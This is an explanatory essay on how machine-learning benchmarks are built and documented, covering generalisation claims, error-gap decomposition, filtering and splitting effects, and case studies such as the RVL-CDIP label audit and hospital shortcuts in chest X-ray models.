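# Documenting How Machine-Learning Benchmarks Are Built, and Whether It Improves Judgements of Generalisation

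## Benchmarks, generalisation and dataset documentation

A machine-learning benchmark is a shared test made up of a set of examples, a correct answer for each, and a rule for scoring a model's answers, so that different research groups can compare their models on the same material. The practice took hold in the late 1980s. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces it to DARPA, the US defence research agency, which had for years funded artificial-intelligence researchers who promised machine translation or object recognition within months or years and never came close. To measure progress, DARPA began to set concrete problems, publish data for building solutions, and score the results on data that the builders had not seen. Bill Highleyman had outlined many of the same principles in a 1959 thesis on recognising handwritten characters, and had mailed the data to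 other researchers.

### An image benchmark and a language benchmark

CIFAR-10 is a small, heavily used image benchmark of tiny photographs, each belonging to one of ten categories, such as frog, truck or ship. A model has to name the category of each picture, and its score is the percentage it gets right. ImageNet works the same way on a larger scale, with photographs from the web and 1,000 categories.

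Each category is a *class*. A picture's *label* is the class assigned to it, and the people who assign labels are *annotators*. CIFAR-10 used paid students, and ImageNet used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The dataset's makers divide the labelled pictures into a *training set* and a *test set*. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the labels in the training set. Researchers then score the model on the test set, which should not have been used in training. *Accuracy* is the share of test examples on which the model's answer matches the label.

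The scoring rule is as much a part of a benchmark as the images are. On ImageNet, researchers often count a model as right if the correct label is among its five best guesses. The best ImageNet model examined in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) scored 96% under that rule and 83% on the same photographs when it had only one guess.

Benchmarks for language models often pair each question with a *reference answer*, which the makers accept as correct, instead of using a fixed list of categories. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024, contains 4,326 short factual questions. For example, the reference answer to "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" is Michio Sugeno. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), one annotator wrote each question and its answer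 and linked to a web page that supported the answer. A second annotator answered the question without seeing the first answer, and the question stayed in only if the two answers agreed.

A model can word a correct reply in many ways, so simple matching against the reference answer is not enough. Wei and colleagues use another language model to mark each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. Allowing a model to decline makes the score harder to interpret. In their 2024 results, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 38% of all the questions correctly and declined only 1%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 29% correctly and declined 35%, but it got 44.5% of the questions it attempted right, against about 38% for GPT-4o. Which model did better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Wei and colleagues combine the percentage correct overall and the percentage correct among attempted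 questions into an F-score, which is 38.4 for GPT-4o and 35.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Why a score has to reach beyond the test

People report benchmark scores because they expect them to hold for examples outside the test. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook chapter *Validity* says of a test's contents that "we almost never care about those particular items". People have already labelled the CIFAR-10 test pictures, so nobody needs a machine to name the objects in them. A program that had stored SimpleQA's reference answers would score close to 100%, but its builders would learn nothing about how it would answer a user's next question.

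*Generalisation* is a model's performance on examples that were not used to build or choose it. Recht and colleagues call it the overarching goal of machine learning, and they point out that nearly every empirical evaluation in the field relies on the assumption that a model with a low error rate on the test set will do similarly well on future examples.

*New Report*, a February 2026 announcement by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) of a longer publication on evaluation statistics, distinguishes two meanings of a benchmark score that evaluators often conflate. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the test's fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. One model can clearly outperform another on the fixed set even when the evidence is too weak to conclude that they differ across the wider universe,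 because the choice of questions adds uncertainty.

Generalising to "similar questions" is still a modest target. People who use a SimpleQA score may want to know how well a model would answer other questions written by the same annotators under the same rules, how well it would answer questions the public types into a chatbot, or how reliable its long replies with dozens of facts would be. Each of these is further from the test than the one before, and Wei and colleagues say they do not know whether a model that is good at short factual answers is also good at long ones. A claim about generalisation therefore means little unless it specifies which new examples it covers.

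When Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures, every model they tested lost accuracy, but the order of the models hardly changed. Similar results for other datasets led the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, to describe rankings, rather than percentages, as the main scientific product of benchmarks. Yet Hardt notes that technology executives quote their company's percentage score on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, to shareholders. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from January 2026, evaluation reports also inform decisions about buying and installing AI systems, while consistent practices for making such evaluations valid and transparent "are only beginning to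 emerge".

### The datasheet

Judging how far a benchmark score generalises requires knowing where the test came from, which researchers have often been unable to find out. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) complained that many datasets came with "little or no documentation" of how their makers had collected them, what population they represented or what uses suited them. They argued that without this information even an expert could not predict with any certainty when a model might fail badly.

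Gebru and colleagues proposed that every public dataset should come with a document of three to five pages covering how its makers collected it, what tests they had run on it and what they recommended it for. They modelled this document on the datasheets that manufacturers publish for electronic components. A capacitor's datasheet gives its operating temperature range, tolerance, dimensions and, in one example they reproduce, a plot of how the capacitance changes over 1,000 hours. Engineers need these details because a part's headline figure does not determine how it will behave in a particular circuit. All resistors follow the same idealised equation, but the temperature range matters much more for a power resistor at high voltage than for a thin-film resistor on a computer motherboard.

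Gebru and colleagues were largely concerned with training data and bias. A study by Joy Buolamwini and Gebru had found that commercial systems for classifying gender from photographs were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men and wrong on up to 33% of darker-skinned women. One of the three aims that Gebru and colleagues set for the datasheet concerns benchmark scores. Anyone who sees how a model performed on a dataset should be able to understand what that performance measure "actually means". The other two aims were to help practitioners decide whether a dataset suits their task, and to make its creators think about choices that they might otherwise make without noticing. The later version of *Datasheets for Datasets*, in *Communications of the ACM*, adds that a researcher with no access to a dataset could build a similar one from its description. It also rejects automatic datasheets, on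 the ground that creators will not reflect on their choices unless they fill in the form by hand.

Gebru and colleagues saw a weakness in the comparison with electronics. No engineer would buy a component without a datasheet, and a manufacturer who leaves out a dangerous use may be liable for the damage. Neither pressure works well for datasets, because researchers readily train and test models on data whose limits they do not know, and it is hard to trace a failure back to the data. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020), a survey of how the field makes and uses datasets, found a culture of using whatever data was available, and quotes one data scientist's rule, "if it is available to us, we ingest it". Documenting a dataset after it has been made is also difficult. Gebru and colleagues tried out their questions on two well-known datasets, one of faces and one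 of film reviews, chosen largely because their makers had documented them unusually well, and still had to answer "unknown" to some of the questions.

Other groups have since produced related formats, such as data cards and dataset nutrition labels. "Datasheet" can refer to any structured written record of how a dataset was made, what it contains and what it is for. For a benchmark, four kinds of record matter most for interpreting the score.

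- The *collection procedure* is the set of sources, search queries, dates, filters and splitting rules by which examples entered the dataset. SimpleQA's annotators could keep a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI's own models was wrong, so the questions are harder than an ordinary run of factual queries.
- *Label selection* is the choice of which categories exist, together with the rule that gives an item one category when several would fit. ImageNet's makers drew their 1,000 classes largely at random from more than 5,000, and later brought in 90 breeds of dog to make the task harder. An ImageNet score is to some extent a measure of skill at telling dogs apart.
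- The *class distribution* is the share of examples in each category. Question sets have no classes in the strict sense, but topics and types of answer play the same part. Dates make up 32.8% of the answers in SimpleQA, which is costly for a model that is bad at dates.
- *Annotation* is the work of attaching labels or reference answers, with the instructions and checks that govern it. RVL-CDIP, a benchmark of scanned documents, has no published instructions for annotators. The reviewers who audited its labels for *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) therefore had to define the categories themselves before they could judge whether a label was wrong.

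*Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026), an audit of 16 text and image benchmarks, proposes a minimum checklist. It includes who produced the content, who labelled it, what is known about the labellers' expertise, and which users or settings the makers intended the benchmark to represent.

### Two claims that need separate evidence

The case for benchmark datasheets depends on the claims that the details of a benchmark's construction affect what a score means, and that documenting those details leads people to better conclusions. These claims are easy to confuse because a striking example of a badly built benchmark can seem like an argument for documentation. The evidence for the two claims is very unequal.

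Researchers can test whether a benchmark's construction affects scores, without involving any readers, by changing how it is built and scoring the same models again. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test, done at Google during a clean-up of SimpleQA. At one stage, with 1,073 questions left, the researchers replaced the single reference figure for each numerical answer with a range of acceptable values. The F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 56.5 to 58.4, though neither the model nor the number of questions had changed. The effect of a flaw does not always show in the total score. Over the whole clean-up, Haas and colleagues discarded 77% of the original questions, many of them near-duplicates, yet Gemini's score only rose from 55.1 to 55.6. They had deliberately favoured questions that leading models got wrong, which made the test harder and may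 have cancelled out the repairs that made it easier. The claim that construction affects scores is well supported by many experiments of this type, on images as well as text.

To learn whether documentation helps, a researcher has to give a datasheet to some people and not to others, then compare what they conclude about a model. Few studies do anything like this. The *Communications of the ACM* version of *Datasheets for Datasets* reports that academics had begun to release datasheets with their data and that Microsoft, Google and IBM were piloting them internally. This is evidence that people will write datasheets, but not that anyone chose a dataset more wisely or read a score more cautiously as a result. Documentation could fail to help if the dataset's maker doesn't know the answer to a question on the form or gets it wrong, or if the user never opens the document or reads it and still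 quotes the headline score.

In the paper that introduced SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues reported the share of date questions and noted that Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. The benchmark quickly became an industry standard, but nobody measured whether readers of its scores took these imbalances into account, so this case does not show that documentation improved their judgement. Haas and colleagues found one of the benchmark's oddest features without a datasheet. They compared the questions with one another and found 119 about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They suspected that near-copies like these often came from a single annotator, but could not check because OpenAI had not released annotator identifiers.

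## How a test score supports a claim about new data

Suppose researchers label several thousand chest X-rays from one hospital by whether the patient has a collapsed lung. They train a model on most of the images and score it on the rest. People could use that score to make three different claims. The first is that the model will do about as well on more X-rays that the same researchers collect and label in the same way. The second is that it will do about as well on another hospital's collapsed-lung dataset. The third is that it will help doctors find collapsed lungs in emergency department patients.

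A test score can be a fair estimate of performance on new data from the same source but a poor guide to performance on other data. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a review of 107 survey papers on evaluation, describes classifiers that were accurate on a chest X-ray dataset but missed a disproportionate share of new cases of collapsed lung. Most of the positive training images showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and the classifiers were detecting the tube. Without the chest-drain images, performance fell by over 20% on clinically relevant subsets of the data. The original score could still have been a fair estimate for more X-rays from the same source, because those would show drains too, but it was a poor guide to performance on untreated patients.

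### What each claim requires

A *same-process claim* is about new examples from the process that produced the test set. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together are sufficient to support it: the model is independent of the test data, the test items are independent draws from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. A distribution here means the range of examples the process could produce, together with how likely each one is.

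An *other-dataset claim* concerns a model's performance on a different dataset for the same task. Liao and colleagues distinguish a task, which is an abstract problem such as finding collapsed lungs, from a learning problem, which is a specific dataset and metric. Many learning problems can represent the same task, and success on one may not carry over to another. Models built for SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, did poorly on material from Amazon reviews and Reddit. To predict whether a score will carry over, a researcher needs to know how the two datasets differ in their sources, categories, labelling and scoring. A researcher who already has the second dataset can run the model on it instead.

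A *real-use claim* needs the most support. The person making it has to know what inputs users will supply, which errors are serious, and whether the scoring rule checks what matters to those users. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) gives the example of a test that checks whether a script runs but ignores the state in which it leaves the computer system, so the score is no evidence about that state. Good performance on the job also doesn't settle whether to use the model. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that the rule for acting on the model's output must reflect the user's interests, be fair across subgroups and have no harmful wider effects.

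### Two error rates and three gaps

Recht and colleagues express the same-process claim with two error rates, defined for a distribution D and a test set S. The *population error*, L_D, is the probability that the model mislabels an example drawn at random from D. The *test error*, L_S, is the fraction of S that the model mislabels, so accuracy is one minus the error. Researchers cannot observe L_D, so they use L_S to estimate it.

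Now suppose someone builds a second test set, S′, by a process as close as possible to the original. The new process has its own distribution, D′. The difference between the two test errors splits into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The equation holds because the middle terms cancel. It is useful because each part has a different cause. L counts errors, so the left-hand side is negative when accuracy falls on the new test.

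The *adaptivity gap*, L_S − L_D, arises when researchers tune models on the test set, so that the test error understates the population error. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) gives an extreme example in which many models answer a test of yes-or-no questions at random, and those that happen to score above 50% vote on each answer. The combined model scores above 50% on that test, by a margin that grows with the number of random models, but it is still guessing on new questions. Liao and colleagues cite studies that found little or no effect of this kind on several heavily reused benchmarks. A datasheet written when a benchmark is released cannot record the adaptivity gap, because the gap depends on how researchers use the test afterwards.

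The *distribution gap*, L_D − L_D′, is the systematic difference between the two construction processes. If the makers of the second set used different search terms or stricter annotators, the effect would appear in this term, however large the two test sets were.

The *generalisation gap*, L_D′ − L_S′, arises from chance in which items were drawn for the new test set, and it is the only part that standard statistics can bound. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula for the standard error of a score s on n items, √(s(1 − s)/n). Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet test has 10,000 images, and the best model on the original test got 72.2% of them right, down from 82.9%. Its standard error is √(0.722 × 0.278 / 10,000) = 0.0045, or 0.45 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, which gives 72.2% plus or minus 0.9 points.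 The interval is widest for a model that scores 50%, at about one point each way, and Recht and colleagues calculate that even a 99.99% interval would be no wider than two points each way. Chance can therefore account for about one point of the 10.7-point drop. The rest has to come from adaptivity or from a difference between the distributions, and one model's scores are not enough to tell which. Recht and colleagues had to compare the rankings of many models to argue for the distribution gap.

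The formula also assumes that the items are independent, which depends on how the makers collected them. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so a model that misreads one passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error of one score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, about what 1,000 unrelated questions would give. Questions that share a passage are easy to identify, but it is much harder to tell when several came from one annotator with a favourite topic, as Haas and colleagues suspected of SimpleQA's questions on Colombian municipalities.

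### The argument for documentation

With this notation, the case for documenting benchmarks is a short argument:

1. A test score estimates performance on the distribution that the construction process defines.
2. Without a record of that process, people outside the project do not know what the distribution is.
3. So they cannot say which new data the score describes.

When a benchmark's makers sample from an existing collection, the link between its score and how it was built is close to a definition. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, calls a benchmark "the part of a population that its construction keeps". The link matters even more for benchmarks that people write from scratch. OpenAI's annotators had no complete list of short factual questions to sample from when they wrote SimpleQA. Miller treats such questions as random draws from a hypothetical, unseen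 "super-population". Only the instructions the annotators followed and the checks their questions had to pass define that population.

The weaker step is inferring from a missing record that the distribution is unknown, because a distribution can be partly known. Recht and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 and ImageNet partly because their makers had documented them carefully, and used the documentation to match even the keywords and search queries behind each class. They still found the original distributions "astonishingly hard to replicate". A good record therefore narrows the range of data that a score might describe but doesn't fix it exactly. People can also learn something about a benchmark that has no record, and two objections to the argument start from that fact.

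### Random splits

Some same-process claims seem to need no documentation. If the makers set aside a random part of a collection as the test set, the test error is an unbiased estimate of the population error, whatever the collection contains. Hardt and Recht show that for a fresh test set of n examples, the likely gap between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and their proof does not depend on where the examples came from. A company that tests a model on a random sample of last month's customer messages can expect a similar error rate on the other messages from that month, and it does not need a datasheet to know where its own messages came from.

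This objection is correct, and it limits what documentation is for. People can calculate the estimate without a datasheet, but because benchmarks are shared, they need one to know what data the estimate applies to. A stranger who downloads the company's messages gets the same error rate but cannot tell whether it applies to business or private clients, or to complaints or orders. Relatedly, Hardt and Recht use "generalisation" to mean doing well on more data from the same source, which is "decidedly *not* about doing well on data from other sources". A reader who doesn't know the source can't tell whether a new dataset comes from a different one.

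A reader has to trust that the data was split at random and that the training and test sets do not overlap. According to Liao and colleagues, 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100, a benchmark related to CIFAR-10, have duplicates in the training set, and removing them lowers model performance by as much as 14% in relative terms. Recht and colleagues note that the cleanest test of generalisation would use a second random split of the original collection that the makers had kept hidden for years. They knew of no such split for either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

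### Inspecting the released data

Inspecting a benchmark's files can reveal a lot, but it does not replace documentation. Li used the data to work out an unstated rule of ogbl-citation2, a benchmark for predicting which papers cite which. The benchmark tests a 2019 paper only if at least six of its references are also in the dataset. Li could find this rule because the full collection of papers was available for comparison. Released files alone do not show what the makers discarded, who judged the items or what the makers never sampled.

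An invented example shows how much the meaning of a score can depend on discarded items. Two benchmarks contain the same 1,000 tax questions with the same reference answers. The first benchmark's makers drew them at random from the questions that reached a charity's specialist advisers last year. The second's makers started with 5,000 random questions from the charity's public phone line and discarded the 4,000 that an older model answered correctly. A new model scores 70% on both because the files are identical.

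On the first benchmark, the score supports the claim that the model would answer about 70% of the specialists' questions correctly, give or take three points. On the second, it applies only to the fifth of phone questions that the older model got wrong. The new model's accuracy on the phone line as a whole is 0.2 × 70% plus 0.8 times its accuracy on the discarded questions, which could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The overall figure is therefore between 14% and 94%. Reading the 1,000 questions would not narrow that range, but readers could learn from a sentence about the filter that they shouldn't quote 70% for the phone line.

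Rankings also depend on how the benchmark was built. Li shows that when a benchmark leaves out a share W of the items, the difference between two models on the full population is (1 − W) times their difference on the kept items plus W times their difference on the excluded ones. Suppose the new model leads a rival by three points on the kept tax questions. If W is 0.8, the two models tie on the full population when the rival leads by 0.75 points on the excluded questions.

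*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, used a pool of models to filter 2,665 questions down to the 1,696 it published. Qwen3.8-27B, which was not in the pool, scored 72.0% on the full set and 59.0% on the published one, so it got about 95% of the 969 removed questions right. Readers can calculate this only because the paper reports both scores.

The model used for filtering also matters. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes multiple-choice legal questions that researchers filtered so that a model could not find the answers from the options alone. They stopped when Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 scored 20.4% with the questions hidden. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which played no part in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items, again with the questions hidden. A note that the makers had removed guessable questions would have been accurate for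 Haiku 4.5 but misleading for GPT-5.6.

A dataset's labels don't show how they were made. A column of "collapsed lung" entries looks the same whether radiologists examined every X-ray or a program searched the patients' reports for the phrase. Paullada and colleagues argue that whether a dataset suits a particular application depends partly on the labour and subjective judgements behind it, and that the common practice of collecting data on a large scale hides both.

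Collecting more data does not correct for uneven selection. In an experiment in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers sampled user-rejected responses about twice as often as other responses, then analysed the sample as if it were random. The bias was as large as that of a typical online opt-in survey, and the researchers note that such selection cannot be detected from the labels alone.

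TIMIT, a speech-recognition benchmark from the late 1980s, has recordings of 630 native speakers of American English. A listener could notice that none of them has a foreign accent but could only guess why. TIMIT's documentation, quoted by Hardt and Recht, explains that the makers also recorded a few people with foreign accents, or with marked speech or hearing abnormalities, but left them off the released disc. Because the makers excluded these speakers deliberately, new recordings made in the same way would lack them too, and a good TIMIT score is no evidence of how well a system recognises their speech.

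Li's audit of ten benchmarks, chosen for their popularity rather than at random, gives some idea of how common such exclusions are. Seven left out between 20% and 99.97% of the units that they evaluate, and five had restrictions that their documentation did not fully describe. Leaving items out does not always change the result. In WN18RR, models predict missing links between word meanings in the public database WordNet. When Li restored the 71,094 meanings that the benchmark omits, one of 15 pairs of models reversed order. That reversal disappeared under a different metric, and also when Li reweighted the restored meanings to match how well connected the original ones were.

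That check was possible because WordNet is available. For three of the ten benchmarks, Li could not even calculate the share of items left out. One of them, FB15k-237, came from a 2013 snapshot of the Freebase database, and nobody distributes that snapshot any more.

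## Collection procedure: sources, filters, dates and splits

The collection procedure determines which examples a test can contain. Benchmark makers know most of its details while they work but find them hard to reconstruct years later, so they should write down at least the following.

| What to record | What a reader can judge from it |
|---|---|
| Source of each item (archive, website, hospital) | Which new data resemble the test, and whether the source predicts the label |
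| Search queries | Which examples of a category the makers could have found |
| Dates when items were created and collected | Whether the data are out of date, and whether a model could have trained on them |
| Inclusion and exclusion filters | Which kinds of example are missing |
| Number of candidates before and after each filter | How strongly the filters shaped the test |
| Duplicates: the definition, the search method and its miss rate | How much of a score could come from memory |
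| Splitting rule | Whether a score applies to new patients, authors or sites, or only to new items from familiar ones |
| Marks left by the source (stamps, watermarks, file names) | Whether a model could find the label without doing the task |

### An archive assembled for lawyers

RVL-CDIP, a benchmark released in 2015, tests whether a model can sort scanned pages into 16 types, such as letter, invoice and résumé. Its 400,000 pages, 40,000 of them for testing, come from about seven million documents that US tobacco companies released through lawsuits and settlements. The benchmark's makers named this source when they released it, but they did not define the 16 types or record how the source had numbered its documents. Reported accuracy has reached 98.8%. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, the October 2026 audit, surveyed 34 papers that report results on the benchmark and found that 23 of them use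 no other benchmark for document classification.

The original makers had warned that the archive's tags were sometimes missing or wrong and that the categories overlapped. The auditors read 1,000 training pages from each category and used them to write the missing definitions. Scanned cheques, for example, appeared under both "budget" and "invoice". The auditors assigned them to "budget" because cheques made up 8.8% of the budget pages but only 3.8% of the invoice pages.

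Seven undergraduate volunteers then checked all 400,000 pages over about two years, and the project lead reviewed every page they marked as wrong or doubtful. They judged 10.5% of the labels to be errors: 5.2% of pages fitted no category, 3.8% belonged in a different one, and 1.5% fitted several. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters, many of which were really memos. Another team would classify some pages differently, so the 10.5% depends on the auditors' criteria. If that figure is roughly right, a model that scores 98.8% must be reproducing most of the wrong labels.

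The auditors counted two pages as duplicates if they were scans of the same page or the same printed form filled in differently, because a model can recognise a document's type largely from its layout. Standard tools compare a compact fingerprint of each image, but miss many pairs of both kinds because scanner noise or different handwriting changes the fingerprint. The auditors instead used an image model to find the ten most similar training pages for each test page. They then compared the visual details and recognised text of each pair, and called it a duplicate only if both matched closely enough. They tested this method on 1,472 pairs they had judged by hand, and it found 82.9% of the duplicates with no false matches.

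By this method, 35.2% of the test pages have a duplicate in the training set, and the true share is probably higher. The rate is 82% for product specifications and 2% for file folders. Among the validation pages, which researchers use for tuning, 35.4% have a duplicate in the training set. Duplicates therefore occur throughout the collection, and a new random split would not remove them.

Models trained on RVL-CDIP scored 1.8 to 4.2 points lower when the auditors kept only the test pages without a duplicate. Harder pages alone do not explain the drop, because most models that had never trained on the benchmark, and only chose among its category names, did about as well on these pages as on the full test. Some of the drop came from label errors, which were more common among the remaining pages. With corrected labels, and models retrained on them, the drop was 0.9 to 3.1 points.

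The companies stamped documents with identification codes to track them through the lawsuits, and 92% of a sample of 11,200 pages have one. The codes differ by type of document, and 99.9% of those on handwritten pages begin with the digit 5. The auditors trained a classifier only on features of the codes, such as their position, size and digits, and it chose the right category for 69.2% of the test pages, compared with about 6% for guessing. A classifier that used only the file names, which come from the same codes, reached 68.8%.

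This shows only that models could use the codes. To test whether they do, the auditors covered the codes with white and scored the models again. Seven image models lost 3.1 to 4.8 points, and Donut, a published model, fell from 95.2% to 84.2%. Most models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP became slightly more accurate. The image models lost 11.6 to 18.3 points on pages with no single clear label and 2.2 to 3.6 points on the others. A code reveals where a page sat in the archive, which helps a model guess the archive's label even when the page itself does not support it.

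When the auditors corrected the labels, removed the codes and dropped the duplicated test pages, the 13 models they retrained scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher than on the original benchmark. This was 1.2 to 1.8 points more than the summed effects of making each change separately. The wrong labels had lowered scores more than the duplicates and codes had raised them. None of this could be worked out from a published score, yet successive versions of LayoutLM, a leading family of models, differ by only 0.19 to 0.82 points.

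Differences also arise after collection, because RVL-CDIP contains images but no text and each research group runs its own text-recognition software. When the auditors switched from the open-source program Tesseract to Amazon's Textract, the same types of model gained 4.1 to 8.3 points. Three of the 23 papers that relied on such software did not name it.

Some problems arise even when a benchmark's source is documented. The makers disclosed that RVL-CDIP's pages came from the tobacco archive, which ends in 2006, but researchers still used it as a general test of document classification. The auditors collected 1,002 pages from other sources that fit 12 of the 16 categories. Most were newer and had never been on paper. Image models trained on RVL-CDIP scored 21.6 to 27.9 points lower on these pages. SigLIP 2, a general image model that was not trained on RVL-CDIP, scored 54.0% on the original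 test and 93.1% on the new pages.

The audit lists ten requirements for a successor:

- published annotation guidelines;
- a low label error rate, which the makers measure and report;
- several labels for documents that have several types;
- a check for duplicates across the splits during construction, when prevention is cheap;
- no sensitive personal data (the auditors found 2,342 US Social Security numbers in RVL-CDIP);
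- a report of every stamp, watermark or other mark that the collection process added;
- a standard text version of every page;
- a second test set from different sources, available from the start;
- recent documents that were never on paper;
- more categories and more languages.

The successor could be much smaller than RVL-CDIP, because pretrained models need fewer labelled examples. Until one exists, the auditors recommend using their corrected version instead of abandoning the benchmark, since no other public test of its size lets research groups compare results.

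### Splits by patient and by date

Test items can be related to training items without being duplicates. Two photographs of one patient's retina are different images, but a model may recognise the patient. *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* (2026) compares two ways of splitting such photographs into training and test sets. The model's macro-F1 was 0.931 when the researchers assigned images individually, and 0.623 when they kept all of a patient's images in the same set. Macro-F1 averages, over the diseases, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms. Splitting by patient also changed the mix of cases, so not all of the fall comes from recognising patients. The AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, fell much less, from 0.976 to 0.934. Guessing gives an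 AUC of 0.5.

Collection dates can distinguish datasets that otherwise look alike. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, studied a model that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. It had an AUC of 0.76 on a set from one institution, collected between February 2020 and February 2021, and 0.67 on another set from the same institution, collected between March 2020 and January 2022. Listing the collection dates as well as the institution would have given readers a reason to ask whether performance might differ, though the dates do not show that time caused the drop.

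Dataset creators also have to explain how their files encode the split. A popular dataset on liver disorders has a last column that its creators added to divide the rows into training and test sets. According to Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking*, the documentation did not explain the columns clearly, and many highly cited papers treated this one as the diagnosis to predict. The intended target was the number of alcoholic drinks a person had per day.

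### The hospital as a shortcut

A test set from the same sources as the training set can give a misleading score even if the two share no patients. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network in Indiana. A model trained on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals and 0.815 on the Indiana X-rays. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the second figure is uncertain, but its whole 95% interval (0.745 to 0.885) lies below the first figure.

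The combined AUC of 0.931 also overstated how well the model performed within each hospital. Its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. The combined figure could be higher than both because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. A model could therefore do well on the combined data just by identifying which hospital an X-ray came from and rating every Mount Sinai patient as higher risk.

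The counts in the paper are enough to estimate how well the hospital alone predicts pneumonia. Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the pneumonia cases in the combined data but only 20.1% of the other X-rays. For a rule that ranks every image in one group above every image in another, the AUC is (1 + the share of all positives that are in the higher group − the share of all negatives that are in it) / 2. Ranking Mount Sinai's X-rays higher gives (1 + 0.915 − 0.201) / 2 = 0.857. When Zech and colleagues ranked the test images by hospital alone, they got 0.861.

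To test whether the difference in rates caused the problem, they built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 at the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is strong evidence because the training sets differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from.

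Fields for each image's source hospital and each hospital's pneumonia rate would have warned users. A note about visible marks would have helped less. Technicians place a metal token on the patient, and the tokens differ between hospitals, but most other regions of the image also revealed the hospital. Makers also cannot report marks they have not noticed. A second network separated X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken in its wards with 100% accuracy. Zech and colleagues learned only afterwards, by looking through the images, that the two used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's X-rays had inverted colours.

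When dataset makers record such fields, anyone can try to predict the label from them alone, much as the RVL-CDIP auditors did with the identification codes. *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms* (2025) describes such a check, using the recording machine's brand, software version, location and cart number. Egele, Jacques Junior and colleagues (2024), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, advise dataset makers to keep these records and to change the dataset if they correlate with the label.

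That advice is a little too strict, because a correlation between source and label can be real. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. Mount Sinai's X-rays were also labelled positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. NIH had not reported its mix of inpatients and outpatients, so Zech and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference in pneumonia rates came from the patients rather than the labelling.

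More recent work suggests that the size of the drop varies a lot. A 2025 systematic review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found lower performance on external data in all six studies it covered. In one, specificity, the share of healthy patients the model correctly clears, fell from 94% to 70% on a group of older trauma patients. In another, accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 91.1% across hospitals. Six studies are too few to say which result is typical.

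### What filtering on the image does to variety

A filter can make a benchmark less varied even if every image that passes it has the right label. ImageNet's makers collected photographs through web searches and paid people to accept or reject each one. Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, asked what ImageNet would have looked like if its images had been selected by their captions alone. They started from LAION-400M, which contains 400 million web images with captions. The captions of 21 million images contained the name of an ImageNet class. Shirali and Hardt kept the images whose captions were also close in meaning to the class's dictionary definition, which excluded, for instance, images with captions about the Puma brand from the class "cougar". After further cleaning, they had 822,000 images in 915 classes, which they named LAIONet.

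Shirali and Hardt found that models trained on ImageNet scored 5 to 12 points lower on LAIONet when every class counted equally. The LAIONet images did not seem harder to recognise, since CLIP, a model that matches images to text and was not trained on ImageNet's labels, had scores on the two datasets within two points of each other. But in almost two-thirds of the classes, the LAIONet images were less like one another than the ImageNet images were, and the ImageNet-trained models did worse in classes where this difference was larger.

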